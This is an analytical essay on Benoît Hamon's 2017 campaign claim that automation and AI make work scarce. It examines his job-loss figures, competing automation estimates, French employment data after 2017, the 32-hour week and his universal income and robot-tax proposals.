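# Benoît Hamon's argument that the digital revolution makes work scarce

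## What Hamon claimed, and when

Benoît Hamon is a French left-wing politician who was the Socialist Party's presidential candidate in 2017. He built his campaign around the claim that computers, robots and artificial intelligence would shrink the total amount of paid work available to people, a process he called the *raréfaction* of work. He concluded that the French should work shorter hours so that more of them could have jobs, which is known as work sharing. He also wanted to partly separate income from employment by paying everyone some money whether or not they held a job.

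From 1997 to 2000, Hamon advised Martine Aubry, the employment minister who brought in France's 35-hour week. President François Hollande made him junior minister for the social economy (cooperatives, mutual societies, associations) in 2012, and he moved to the education ministry in April 2014, when Manuel Valls became prime minister. Valls dropped him that August after he publicly criticised the government's economic policy. The political scientist Susan Milner writes in *Universal basic income and a tax on robots* (2017) that he was from then on the unofficial leader of the *frondeurs*, the government's critics inside its own party.

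Hamon won the Socialist primary of January 2017 with 36.5% in the first round and 58.7% in the run-off against Valls. Three months later he took 6.36% in the presidential election. Revelles (2019), in *Discours de Benoît Hamon à la bourse du travail de la Seyne-sur-Mer*, analyses a speech he gave in February 2018. By then he had left the party and was touring universities, still trying to recover from that defeat.

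France had long had mass unemployment when Hamon made his argument. In January 2017, AFP's *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future* (2017) put the unemployment rate at around 10% and youth unemployment at more than double that. The legal working week was 35 hours, though most French workers worked longer. Growth was so weak that Hamon spoke of the country chasing half a point of it.

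None of this was, on its own, evidence that machines were causing unemployment. AFP compared the French figure with a rate of about 6% in Germany, which it called a global centre of highly automated manufacturing. If robots were already the main cause of French unemployment, one would expect a higher rate in Germany, although other differences between the two countries also affect unemployment. Hamon's claim therefore has to be judged mostly as a prediction.

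### From August 2016 to the run-off

Hamon planned to announce his candidacy in July 2016, once parliament had finished with a contested labour law. He postponed the announcement because of the attack in Nice on 14 July, according to a *Libération* article that French Fresh News (2016) reposted. On 22 July he published a video inviting supporters to a meeting in Saint-Denis, north of Paris, where he planned to present the first outlines of his campaign. He declared his candidacy on 16 August. From the start he wanted to raise the SMIC, the legal minimum wage, and shorten the working week towards 32 hours.

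At Saint-Denis, on 28 August, Hamon promised free homework help to every pupil who wanted it and a new way of guiding pupils at the end of lower secondary school. The think tank Institut Montaigne's *Analyse des propositions Benoît Hamon* takes only these promises from the speech, and neither concerns automation. His proposal for shorter hours can therefore be dated securely to August 2016, but the forecast that was supposed to justify it is easiest to date to January 2017, when the press covered it widely.

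French institutions had meanwhile begun to look at universal income without Hamon. According to Institut Montaigne, the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital affairs, proposed in January 2016 to examine the competing versions. A Senate mission recommended three-year trials that October. (About 76% of Swiss voters had rejected a much more generous version in June.) Milner traces Hamon's figure of 750 euros a month to a 2016 projection by the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, another think tank. Hamon used a forecast about work to justify the proposal and presented both in a national campaign.

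*Le Monde* interviewed Hamon on 4 January 2017, and in the headline, as listed by Basic Income News (2017), he called universal income the new social protection. The first televised primary debate followed on 12 January, and DW's *Fragile French left holds fractious debate* (2017) reported that polls narrowly favoured Arnaud Montebourg, a former economy minister. Hamon led the first round on 22 January. By the time he and Valls debated alone on 25 January, the choice between them was work for all or a universal income, as Revue Politique et Parlementaire summarised it.

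### The argument in five steps

Hamon made his case in interviews and debates, a sentence or two at a time. Put in order, it runs like this.

1. Digital technology replaces human tasks in many sectors. "We know that we are going to have an upheaval," he said of the digital revolution, in a remark that ENS's *Travail, emploi, chômage*, a collection of press quotations from the primary season, reproduces. He added that 43% of French jobs would be under threat. This is a forecast, though anyone who has used a supermarket self-checkout can see where it starts from.

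2. New jobs will not make up for the loss, so work becomes rarer. "In many fields work is going to be much rarer," he said in the same remark. This too is a forecast. It needs the replacement of tasks in step 1, and it needs something more: that compensation effects will be too weak. These are the ways in which automation creates jobs elsewhere, for instance when cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, or when new machines bring new tasks. Hamon's quoted remarks assert the shortfall without arguing for it. Valls denied precisely this point, telling the audience on 25 January that some jobs would go and others would emerge.

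3. Growth can no longer be relied on to restore full employment. "Our model of development is outdated," Hamon said on the television channel France 2, complaining that France was running after half a point of growth and sacrificing its labour code and social model to it. Three claims sit together here: a diagnosis (growth is weak), a forecast (it will stay weak) and a value judgement (a little more of it is not worth the price). None of them needs robots.

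4. The work that remains should be shared. His sentence about much rarer work ends "so it must be shared", and that "so" makes the step depend on the forecast in step 2. The "must" is a value judgement about who should bear a shortage. But he also wanted shorter hours for the sake of well-being at work and to bring down the unemployment that already existed, and those reasons would survive if the forecast failed.

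5. Income should depend less on having a job. In his primary programme, which Institut Montaigne quotes, Hamon promised a *revenu universel d'existence* (universal income, or RUE) that would "eradicate severe precarity" and help define a new relationship to work and free time. He meant it to reach 750 euros a month for every adult, after a narrower first stage. This is a value judgement. It leans on the forecast in one version of the case, which *Le Monde* summarised on 27 January in an article that French Fresh News' *Primary to left* (2017) reposted: in the long run some people will never find a place on the labour market, and the community owes them support because the system has failed them.

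According to the same *Le Monde* summary, Hamon blamed the coming scarcity of work on both structurally slow growth in Western economies and progress in computing and artificial intelligence. The two causes are connected because the total number of hours worked in a country equals its output divided by its output per hour. If output grows by 1% a year while output per hour grows by 1.5%, total hours fall by about 0.5% a year. If output also grows by 1.5%, total hours stay the same, however many tasks machines have taken over.

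So the argument holds only if technology raises output per hour faster than output grows. When growth is weak, even unremarkable technology can make work scarcer. That may be why the sociologist Dominique Méda, interviewed by AFP, praised Hamon for asking what happens "if economic growth doesn't come back" and did not mention robots in the remark. The digital part of the argument is more awkward, because an upheaval on the scale Hamon described should cause a surge in output per hour, which statisticians measure.

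### How firmly he put it

Hamon phrased his claim more carefully than his reputation suggests. He introduced his prediction that work would become much rarer as "my analysis" and limited it to "many fields". He cited the 43% figure in the French conditional (*seraient menacés*), which speakers use to report something without vouching for it. In late January he made a stronger statement to the press: "I expect that the digital revolution is going to make work increasingly rare." He still presented this as an expectation, but no longer limited it to certain fields. He called his plan "a long-term project", and in none of these statements did he say when work would become scarce or by how much it would shrink. This makes the forecast hard to refute and a poor guide to how fast a government ought to act.

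Within a single sentence, Hamon went from saying that work becomes "much rarer in many fields" to saying that work as a whole must be shared. The second claim does not follow from the first, because total work can hold steady if other fields expand. French farming lost most of its workers over the twentieth century, and the country did not run out of jobs.

Others stated the claim more strongly than Hamon did. *Le Monde*'s summary of his argument called the scarcity of jobs inexorable. In March 2017 the think tank Fondation Concorde published a hostile analysis, *Analyse du programme économique de Benoît Hamon*, which called the claim his "basic postulate" and said he thought France should accept the growing scarcity of work rather than try to remedy it.

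It seems fair to call Hamon's claim a "postulate", given how little argument the quoted statements contain, but not to accuse him of resignation. As the Socialist nominee, he promised 100 billion euros of investment over five years and 500,000 jobs in the social economy. He also proposed a levy on firms that replace workers with machines (the robot contribution, or "robot tax") to finance a fund that would create as many new jobs as disappeared. But if the fund did replace every lost job, work would not become scarcer, and the case for sharing a shrinking amount of it would no longer hold. The most charitable reading is that Hamon was forecasting what would happen if governments did nothing.

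### What exactly would be scarce

"Rarer work" can mean fewer jobs, or fewer total hours of paid work, perhaps spread over just as many jobs. It can also mean that stable jobs become rare while insecure ones multiply, with no fall in total jobs or hours.

Hamon's words best fit a fall in the total hours of work, because work sharing divides hours. If the country needs fewer hours of labour, it can keep the same number of people employed by shortening everyone's week. Otherwise, some people keep full-time jobs and others have none. Hamon therefore thought there would be fewer jobs without work sharing, the outcome *Le Monde* described when it wrote of people who would never find a place.

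Figures like the 43% usually count automatable jobs, meaning jobs whose tasks machines could technically do, whether or not any employer will replace the worker. They don't estimate how many jobs will be left or how many new ones will appear, so the 43% figure probably supports the bleaker outcome less directly than it seems to.

There is also some support for the reading about stable jobs. Milner gives Hamon's premise as fewer jobs *and* "decreasing protection for workers", and as nominee Hamon proposed a common set of rights for workers whom the labour code did not cover. But this complaint is separate from the claim that work is becoming scarce. A driver who works sixty hours a week for a platform has no shortage of work. Evidence that French jobs were becoming less secure would have strengthened Hamon's case for better protection but not his forecast.

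### Reasons that need no forecast

Hamon also freely used several arguments for a universal income that have nothing to do with the future of work, most plainly poverty. Multitudes (2017), a French journal, summarised an article in which he described universal income as a new pillar of social protection that would help to fight poverty and that the French could choose or decline. The summary does not present it as an adjustment that technology forces on the country.

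The poverty Hamon meant already existed. France's minimum income benefit, the RSA, was means-tested and mostly closed to people under 25, and Institut Montaigne cites an estimate that only 64% of those entitled to its basic form received it. That is a good reason to pay the RSA automatically and open it to the young, but a weaker reason to send money to people with comfortable salaries. His forecast that work would become scarce gave a stronger reason to include them, because if anyone might lose their job, everyone has a stake in an income that doesn't depend on having one.

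Bad jobs gave Hamon another reason. He argued that smartphones and computers had become "electronic leashes" that let distress at work follow employees home, and he called for new rules to protect them. Renaissance Numérique's *L'Observatoire numérique 2017* (2017) includes the phrase in its account of his digital proposals. The same concern can also support a universal income, since people with a little guaranteed money can more easily refuse a job that makes them ill. But the problem here is too much work, whereas elsewhere Hamon argues that digital technology will take work away.

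Hamon also appealed to autonomy, and stressed it more as time went on. As a candidate in the 2019 European elections, he told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that the main thing to win was greater autonomy for the individual at work, and he presented the universal income as a means to it. During the presidential campaign, Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017) had argued along similar lines in *Les clés d'un nouveau modèle social*, calling for an income both unconditional and sufficient, so that work could take on a new meaning. Sufficiency is the demanding condition, because an income lets workers turn down bad jobs only if they can live on it. Whether 750 euros a month would have been enough depends on rents and prices, not on forecasts about robots.

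## The job forecasts he relied on

In the first televised debate of the primary, in January 2017, Hamon warned that robots could eliminate three million jobs in France. Elsewhere that month he said that 43% of French jobs were under threat. The technology news site Tech Monitor reported the first figure as possible job losses by 2020.

The figure comes from *Les classes moyennes face à la transformation digitale* (2014), a report on the French middle classes by the management consultancy Roland Berger, but the report gives the year as 2025. The consultants used an official projection for 2020 as their baseline, which may be why Hamon or a reporter attached the wrong deadline to the figure.

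The 43% figure is harder to trace, because no known study gives exactly that share for France. Hamon very probably meant the 42% (41.7% before rounding) in the same consultancy report, and the one-point difference is unimportant. The quotation in the ENS collection comes from the newspaper *Direct Matin*, so the mistake may not be his.

More importantly, the two numbers measure different things. The 42% is the share of jobs that could be automated over about twenty years. Applied to the 25.7 million jobs France had in 2010, it comes to nearly 11 million. The three million is a projected loss by 2025, equal to about 11% of the 27.1 million jobs the labour ministry expected for 2020. The gap exists because a machine that can do a job may cost more than the worker, be hard to install, or run into regulation and public resistance. Roland Berger warned that its 42% ignored all of this and that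 not all of those jobs would be automated.

A year later Hamon was vaguer. In the February 2018 speech that Revelles transcribed, he spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, gave no date and credited the estimate to big American firms.

### How the consultants got to three million

The labour ministry's statistics department, DARES, had projected that employment would grow from 25.7 million in 2010 to 27.1 million in 2020. It assumed that output would grow by 1.9% a year and productivity by 1.4%. Employment would therefore grow by about 0.5% a year, which over ten years gives roughly the projected increase.

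Roland Berger then supposed that productivity would rise much faster. It removed many of the new jobs from the projection and assumed that machines would replace a fifth of the highly automatable existing jobs. This left 24.1 million jobs in 2025. The famous figure of three million is the difference between that number and 27.1 million.

The calculation compares a figure for 2025 with one for 2020, and many of the "lost" jobs existed only in a projection. Compared with actual employment in 2010, the fall is about 1.6 million, roughly half as large. The calculation also assumes that employers will automate a fifth of the jobs in the 42% by 2025. That share could be a tenth or a half, and the 42% figure gives no basis for choosing between them.

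A bigger problem for Hamon's argument is that the consultants' figure left out compensation effects, meaning new activities and the stimulus that higher productivity can give to the rest of the economy. The consultants called it a "gross" loss for this reason. Hamon needed these effects to be weak, and a figure that excludes them can't be evidence that they are. The report did say that new jobs would not match the old ones in skills, location or position in the chain of production. But this is a claim about which workers and towns would suffer, and it is compatible with any net change in the number of jobs.

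The report also called for France to automate faster. It reported 1.25 robots per 1,000 employees in France, compared with 2.70 in Germany, and attributed the loss of many French factory jobs to the shortage of robots.

### Why one method gives 42% and another 9%

The 42% figure adapts to France a US estimate that Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They had experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels, using traits that machines of the time handled badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. As La Fabrique de l'industrie's *Numérique et emploi* (2017) explains, the more of these traits an occupation has, the closer its probability of automation comes to zero.

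The model extended the experts' judgement to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted everyone working in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, which came to 47% of American employment. Roland Berger applied the same probabilities to the mix of occupations in France. This assumes that French bookkeepers, for example, do much the same work as each other and as American bookkeepers.

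Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn dropped the second assumption in a 2016 paper for the OECD. They used a survey that asks individual workers what tasks they do, estimated how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and gave each worker a separate score. Only 9% of jobs scored above 70%. A table in Chatham House's *Automation, digitalization and employment in France* lists this figure beside the 42% and shows that the 42% came from assessing whole occupations and the 9% from assessing individual tasks.

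An invented example shows how much this can change. Suppose there are 100,000 accounting clerks, an occupation to which the first method gives a 95% probability.

| What the clerks mostly do | Number | Individual score | At high risk by occupation? | At high risk by individual tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | 15,000 | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Enter invoices and settle disputes with suppliers | 50,000 | 55% | Yes | No |
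| Advise managers and train colleagues | 35,000 | 35% | Yes | No |

The first method counts all 100,000 clerks as at high risk and the second counts 15,000, although both use the same technology and cut-off. The underlying point, which the economist Gautié makes in his teaching slides, is that one occupation can vary a good deal between firms, industries and countries.

The lower figure also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on the 70% line. It leaves out the 50,000 clerks in the middle row, though software could take over a large part of their day and their employer might then need fewer of them.

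Lower estimates from French institutions were available when Hamon was campaigning. *L'effet de l'automatisation sur l'emploi* (2016), from the government's policy institute France Stratégie, put about 15% of employees in easily automatable jobs. The Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an official advisory council on employment, published the first volume of its *Automatisation, numérisation et emploi* (2017) in January 2017, the month of the primary. La Fabrique de l'industrie's *Comprendre les termes du débat numérique et emploi* (2017) gives the council's estimate as 10% and adds that nearly half of all jobs could change greatly in content without disappearing.

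Hamon therefore quoted a figure about four times the council's. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang, who favoured a universal income, acknowledged both ends of the range, and he could have done the same with little harm to his argument. Hamon's side had treated the share of jobs that could be automated as a forecast of job losses, and his opponents were no more careful. Fondation Concorde wrote that the OECD expected the digital revolution to destroy only 9% of jobs, when 9% was the share that could be automated.

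### From automatable jobs to less work

Even if the 42% had been exactly right, work would not have to become scarcer, and an example from Hamon's 2018 speech helps to explain why. A supermarket with 200 employees and ten million euros in sales installs gates that scan a full trolley at once. Sales stay the same and the staff falls to 40. Hamon asked who would pay for pensions once the contributions of 160 employees had gone.

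But the shop also saves the 160 salaries it has stopped paying. If competition forces it to cut its prices, customers have more to spend on other things, which other people have to produce. Some of the money pays the firm that builds and repairs the gates. The owners may keep the rest as profit, and the effect on jobs then depends on whether they invest it in France, spend it abroad or leave it in the bank. All this could create 160 new jobs, or fewer, or more. The economist Jean Tirole was right to insist, in Le Point (2018), that work "is not a fixed quantity", but this alone doesn't guarantee that there will be enough of it.

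According to Roland Berger, French industry lost 2.1 million of its 5.3 million jobs between 1980 and 2012, and productivity gains explain 64% of the loss. Total employment in France still grew. Cheaper manufactured goods left households with more money to spend on services, and service firms hired more workers.

The consultants doubted that this could happen again, and their reason is the best one for taking Hamon's forecast seriously. If software replaces office workers as machines replaced factory workers, the people who lose office jobs will have no obvious other sector to move to. The consultants' evidence was weaker than their argument. They pointed to three large insurers that cut between 21% and 46% of their staff from 2008 to 2012. At Allianz, revenue rose by 15% while staff fell, which fits the argument. But AIG, which made the deepest cuts, also lost 31% of its revenue. It had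 nearly collapsed in the financial crisis and was selling off businesses.

Kyrou and Moulier Boutang cite a rise in the number of childminders and family helpers in France, from about 176,000 in 1990 to 663,800 in 2012. Secretarial and unskilled factory work collapsed over the same period. Many new jobs did appear, then, though they are badly paid.

By 2018 the government expected technology to create about as many jobs as it threatened. In *Question écrite n° 14320*, the deputy Lardet cited a World Economic Forum forecast of 75 million jobs lost worldwide and 133 million created. The labour ministry replied that 10% to 20% of jobs in France were threatened and that technology would create another 10% to 20%. Taken at face value, those ranges allow anything from a net loss of a tenth of all jobs to a net gain of a tenth. A forecast in 2017 that reflected the uncertainty would probably have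 had a similarly wide range.

### Benanav's objection: slow growth, not machines

Aaron Benanav, an American economic historian, agrees that the world has too few good jobs but denies that automation is the reason. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that world industry has suffered from overcapacity since the 1970s. Too many producers compete for the same markets, so firms invest less and output grows slowly. Services have not replaced industry as a source of growth, because productivity there is hard to raise. When output grows slowly, ordinary improvements in productivity shrink the workforce, and inside a factory these job losses look the same as those caused by robots.

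His main evidence is that productivity growth in rich countries has slowed instead of surging. Roland Berger's own figures fit this rather well. Productivity growth in industry fell from 4.1% between 1990 and 2000 to 0.6% between 2010 and 2012, although the later period is short and follows a deep recession. The contrast between France and Germany also appears between France and South Korea. In figures from Fondation Concorde, South Korea had 531 robots per 10,000 employees and 3.4% unemployment, while France had 127 robots and 9.6%.

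Hamon can partly answer this objection, since he blamed weak growth as well as computing. But the digital revolution then accounts for much less of the scarcity of work. If weak demand is the problem, a levy on robots does not address it.

Benanav doesn't expect mass unemployment either. He expects people to take insecure, poorly paid work because they can't afford to go without a job. His view is closer to the complaint that *stable* jobs are disappearing than to a prediction that total hours will fall.

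### What happened after 2017

French unemployment fell from 9.6% at the time of the campaign to about 7% in early 2023, according to INSEE, the national statistics office. It then rose slightly, but in 2025 it was still well below its level during the campaign. INSEE counted more than 28 million people in work in 2024, over a million more than in 2017 and about four million more than in the consultants' scenario for 2025. The share of people aged 15 to 64 with a job rose from about 65% to about 69%.

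Total hours worked in France rose along with employment, since the average worker put in roughly 1,500 hours a year at both ends of the period, according to OECD figures. The added jobs therefore did not come from spreading the same work over more people. Output per worker was lower in 2023 than in 2019. If machines were rapidly displacing people, total hours would fall and output per worker would rise.

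Generous subsidies more than doubled the number of apprentices, which accounts for part of the rise in employment and probably some of the weak productivity. Hamon could fairly reply that he was describing what would happen if governments did nothing, but employment rose too much for that to make the predicted loss of three million jobs credible.

The forecast with a specific date was therefore wrong in the sense in which Hamon used it, because France did not have three million fewer jobs in 2020 or in 2025. Three million particular jobs may well have disappeared and been replaced by others, since firms close posts and open new ones all the time. Employment totals can't show whether this happened, but even if it did, it would not make work scarce.

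Barichella (2026), in a study of AI up to 2035, finds no significant rise in unemployment in the European Union, the United States or China during the first years of generative AI, from 2022 onward. The study attributes the small changes in unemployment mainly to wars, trade tensions and the recovery from the pandemic.

### The longer-run claim and current AI

AI has brought new large estimates of jobs at risk, and people are misreading them in the same way as the old ones. SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026) opens with an estimate that AI threatens nearly five million French jobs by the end of the decade. The estimate comes from a study by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents, a research group that tracks threatened and emerging jobs. At a 2026 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, deputies heard that the study gives a percentage of tasks that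 AI could potentially automate and does not predict the destruction of five million jobs.

Axelle Arquié, an economist who co-founded the group, nonetheless spoke at the hearing of preparing for a massive shock and a costly transition. The two positions are compatible, because a country can end up with as many jobs as before even if a great many people go through years of trouble. Bocquet (2026) writes in *Reconversions professionnelles après un choc technologique* that displaced workers should in theory move quickly to growing sectors but in practice don't. This gives a government reason to support people between jobs even if the total amount of work never falls.

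Estimates of the share of jobs exposed have grown further apart. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) cites recent ones ranging from 5% to 60%, and notes that a job "at risk" will not necessarily disappear.

The sceptics of 2017 may still be wrong, because the reassuring estimates rested on what machines could do at the time. Frey and Osborne treated originality as a barrier to automation, and Roland Berger expected creative and artistic work to be safe. AI systems now write software, draft legal documents and make pictures, and AI agents carry out long office tasks with little supervision. The OECD's 9% and the council's 10% are as out of date as the 42%, and they are probably too low, which favours Hamon. Barichella warns of a possible "tsunami" in office jobs from 2028, and most people in Western countries earn their living from office work.

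The first step of Hamon's argument, that digital technology can replace human tasks in many sectors, looks much stronger than it did in 2017. The second step, that new work will not make up for the loss, remains unproven. To support it, he said in the 2018 speech that work took up 70% of a person's waking life around 1900 and 16% in 2014. If those figures are roughly right, humanity needs less labour per person than it used to. But most of that decline came from longer schooling, retirement, holidays and shorter working weeks, while the number of jobs in France was rising.

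His forecast would look right if French output per hour began to rise quickly while total hours worked fell for several years outside a recession. Neither had happened by 2025. But AI agents that can do much of an office worker's job are too recent for the past decade's employment figures to rule out his forecast.

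## Sharing work and separating income from jobs

Shorter hours follow more directly from Hamon's forecast than his other two proposals do. If machines raise output per hour by 9.4% and French firms sell no more than before, the country needs 8.6% fewer hours of work, which is the difference between a 35-hour week and a 32-hour week. If everyone moves to 32 hours, nobody has to lose a job. Monthly pay can also stay the same, because employers can afford to pay 9.4% more for an hour that produces 9.4% more.

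France was not in that position in 2017. Output per hour was growing slowly, and Hamon also wanted a shorter week to reduce existing unemployment, which requires a different calculation. A workshop with 32 employees who each work 35 hours a week uses 1,120 hours of work. If each employee works 32 hours instead, the workshop needs 35 people, or about 9.4% more, to fill the same hours. This holds only if total hours and output per hour stay fixed. If rested employees produce 4% more per hour, the workshop needs only about 5% more people, and if higher costs drive customers away, it needs fewer hours of work.

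Someone also has to pay the three new people. If each costs the employer 3,000 euros a month and the others keep their full pay, the extra cost is 108,000 euros a year. During the primary, Hamon proposed lowering the charges of firms that cut hours. Fondation Concorde took this to mean he would reserve the CICE, a tax credit that lowered labour costs, for firms that moved towards 32 hours. It warned that firms would lose either output or the credit, and predicted that unemployment would reach 12.2%.

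Hamon's final programme was milder. It promised to encourage voluntary, negotiated collective reductions in hours. Firms with more than 50 employees would have to give something in return for the CICE, but they could offer jobs, research or innovation instead of shorter hours. That removes most of the trap, but it also makes the effect on employment much smaller, since many firms would presumably have kept the 35-hour week.

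Hamon's team budgeted 2.3 billion euros a year for firms that cut hours, a figure reproduced in Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon*. At 36,000 euros per job, this would cover the full cost of about 64,000 new jobs, in a country with more than 2.5 million unemployed. The state would recover some of this money through taxes and lower unemployment benefits, so the number of jobs could be higher, but it would still be small compared with the number of unemployed.

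### The evidence from the 35-hour week

The Aubry laws of 1998 and 2000 had already cut the legal working week from 39 hours to 35. Keeping total hours the same after such a cut requires 11.4% more workers. France had roughly 15 million private-sector employees, so even if the laws had reached only half of them, replacing all the lost hours with new hires would have created over 800,000 jobs. IGAS, the government's social affairs inspectorate, estimated the gain at 350,000 jobs in an unreleased 2016 report, which deputies cited in an Assemblée nationale amendment proposing a trial of the 32-hour week.

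Shorter hours may not have created all 350,000 jobs. An Assemblée nationale inquiry into working time noted that firms paid lower social contributions if they hired more low-skilled workers while cutting hours. Cheaper labour can create jobs without any sharing of work. Hamon planned to combine the same two measures, so the estimate is a fair guide to his package, but it doesn't separate the effect of sharing work from the effect of cheaper labour.

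Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer tried to isolate the effect of hours on employment in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Labor Economics*. For historical reasons, Alsace-Moselle has two more public holidays than the rest of France. Employers there could count them towards the required reduction in hours, so they had to cut hours by less. If work sharing creates jobs, employment should have grown faster in the rest of France, but they found no significant difference.

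The test is clever but weak, because two days are less than 1% of a working year. Even perfect sharing would have produced a difference of only about 1% in employment, which is hard to detect. The sociologist Olivier Godechot has since disputed whether evidence from Alsace-Moselle can settle the question at all.

Fondation Concorde offers worse evidence. It compares unemployment of 7.8% in 2002 with 9.6% in 2017 and concludes that the 35-hour week did not help, although the 2008 financial crisis came in between. It also blames the shorter week for a 48% rise in French hourly labour costs between 2000 and 2016, while German costs rose by 29%. But the same table shows rises of 45% in Italy and 46% in the Netherlands, neither of which had a 35-hour law. Of the countries listed, only Germany and the United Kingdom had much smaller increases.

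A subsidised 32-hour week would probably have created some jobs, though far fewer than a simple division of working hours implies. Left-wing deputies have continued to promote the idea since Hamon's defeat. One Assemblée nationale bill proposed lower employer contributions for firms that cut average working time to 1,460 hours a year, equivalent to 32 hours a week.

### 750 euros for everyone

Work sharing tries to give more people jobs, but their income still depends on having one. The universal income responds to the possibility that some people will never have a job. *Revenus universels* (Allègre, 2017) defines such an income as an equal cash payment made individually to every member of a community, with no means test and nothing required in return.

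In the primary, Hamon promised to introduce a universal income in three stages. In 2017 he would raise the RSA by about 10% to 600 euros a month, pay it automatically to everyone entitled to it, and give the same amount to everyone aged 18 to 25 whatever their resources. He would then extend the payment to all adults, and finally raise it to 750 euros. He did not rule out an income ceiling of around 2,000 euros a month at the second stage, which would have made the payment much less universal.

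Hamon estimated that his universal income would eventually cost 300 billion euros a year. Institut Montaigne's central estimate was 349 billion, within a range of 305 to 424 billion. It started with the cost of paying 51.6 million adults 9,000 euros each, about 464 billion, and subtracted what the state could save or raise. The top of the range assumes that the state ends the benefits the payment would replace and taxes spouses separately, which together provide 41 billion. The central estimate assumes that the state also abolishes most tax breaks and halves tax evasion, bringing total savings and revenue to 116 billion. To reduce the cost to 305 billion, close to Hamon's own figure, the state would also have to abolish family benefits and the tax reduction for children.

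For comparison, France's ten existing minimum benefits together cost about 24 billion a year, according to Terra Nova's *Pour un minimum décent* (2016).

Pierre-Alain Muet, a Socialist deputy who defended the scheme, objected to totals of this kind. In *Le revenu universel, socle d’une refondation de la protection sociale* (2017), he pointed out that the government would recover much of the money through tax. A manager who receives 750 euros a month and pays 750 euros more in tax is no better or worse off, yet the payment adds 9,000 euros a year to the total. He is right, so 349 billion euros greatly overstates what the country would give up. But the government would still have to collect the money, and income tax brought in only about 74 billion euros a year. Tax rates would have to rise steeply, which would change how people behave.

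The full version would have completely separated the right to an income from employment, but 750 euros a month would not have been enough for most people to live on without a job. It was below the poverty line for a single person, which was about 1,000 euros a month, and was about 65% of the net minimum wage (SMIC).

Allègre distinguishes two cases for a universal income. The social-democratic case aims to repair the safety net and needs only an amount near the RSA. The other case is based on the end of full employment and needs an amount high enough that people can really choose not to work. The philosopher André Gorz, who made the second case, called a very low payment a subsidy to employers, because people would still need jobs and could afford to accept lower wages. Hamon also argued from the end of full employment, but he proposed a payment near the RSA. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang wanted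 1,100 euros and doubted that a slightly larger RSA could give anyone autonomy, but they put the gross cost of their proposal at 871 billion euros a year.

### The letter by Piketty and colleagues

On 25 January 2017, three days after the first round of the primary, ten researchers, including Dominique Méda and the inequality economist Thomas Piketty, published an open letter in *Le Monde* supporting Hamon's universal income. The version they supported was narrower than the one he had promised. BIEN's *Piketty's basic income comments cause confusion* (2017) quotes their view that it "would hardly make sense" to pay 600 euros to people earning 2,000 or 5,000 euros and take it back in tax. They wrote that Hamon had never said he would pay every adult, and that the system could be limited to people on less than 2,000 euros. He had left that possibility open, but he had also promised to reach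 the whole population.

The signatories preferred to add a supplement directly to the payslips of people in stable jobs. Piketty explained a few days later that public agencies would pay those who had no job, worked very few hours or had several small employers. Nicole Teke of the French Movement for Basic Income replied that this would create a two-speed system separating stable workers from everyone else.

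A universal payment and a payslip supplement can give people exactly the same money as long as their employment doesn't change. When someone loses a job, the universal payment continues, but the supplement stops with the payslip and an agency has to take over. Allègre notes that the RSA relied on quarterly declarations, so help often came late. That delay would matter a good deal in the labour market Hamon predicted, where many people would move in and out of scarce jobs. Piketty supported the payment, but according to BIEN he thought automation would change working life less than others believed, so his support should not be read as agreement with Hamon's forecast.

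### The version of March 2017

By March, Hamon had adopted something close to the researchers' design as his first stage. Muet described a payslip line showing the universal income after income tax. The economists Madec and Timbeau write in *« RUE »* that a single person would receive 600 euros a month minus 27.4% of gross income. A married couple filing taxes together would average their incomes, apply the same formula and double the result.

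Hamon's programme illustrated the reform with three households. The last column applies the rule, taking the gross SMIC as 1,480 euros.

| Household | Monthly income before | After | Gain | Gain by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student working one day a week | €231 | €749 | €518 | €519 |
| Farmer or childminder on half the SMIC | €576 | €973 | €397 | €397 |
| Couple, both on the SMIC | €2,304 | €2,694 | €390 | €389 |

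The incomes in the table are net, and 27.4% of gross pay is about 35% of net pay. The payment therefore reaches zero at about 2,190 euros gross, or 1,700 euros net. Yet the programme promised gains to people earning up to 2,200 euros *net*, which looks like a confusion of gross and net pay.

Under Hamon's universal income formula, people earning more than 1,700 euros net a month would have owed a tax instead of receiving a payment. This tax would have been lower than the income tax they already paid until their earnings reached 1.9 times the gross minimum wage (SMIC), about 2,800 euros gross or 2,200 net, where the two were equal. A worker earning 2,000 euros net would have received a small tax cut but no payment.

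The "before" column is more misleading, because it includes only wages. The reform would also have abolished the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low-paid workers. Under the formula in IPP (2017), with the flat amount then at about 525 euros, a single person earning 576 euros a month with no other income could already claim roughly 300 euros. Anyone who did so would have gained about 90 euros from Hamon's reform, not 397. Those who never claimed, whom Muet put at 40% of the people entitled, would have gained the larger amount. Much of the benefit would therefore have come from automatically paying people what they were already entitled to.

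The narrower scheme would have cost far less. Institut Montaigne estimated 39 billion euros a year and Muet about 35 billion. Madec and Timbeau calculated a net cost of 30 billion, or 49 billion including young adults still on their parents' tax returns. In their simulation, which left out pensioners and any change in behaviour, the poverty rate fell from 13.4% to 8.5% and the poorest tenth of households gained 38% on average. These effects are large for the money, and they do not depend on whether automation makes work scarce.

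The March version separated income from employment much less than the primary version. It guaranteed 600 euros to working-age adults with no resources, but a single person over 25 who already received the RSA would have gained only about 65 euros. The main change was for people under 25, who mostly had no right to the RSA. A jobless person married to a well-paid one could receive nothing if the couple kept filing taxes jointly, and would still depend on their spouse's job.

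In *Mon projet*, an easy-read edition of his programme, Hamon (2017) said that the universal income would eventually go to everyone, including pensioners, and rise to 750 euros. He compared it with Social Security, which also took years to build.

### Making robots contribute

A firm that replaces workers with machines, as in Hamon's supermarket example, stops paying social contributions on their wages. Hamon's first answer, on his campaign website, was to charge contributions on "the whole of the added value", as VICE's *A French Presidential Candidate Wants to Tax Robots to Save Human Workers* translated it. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and it covers both wages and profits.

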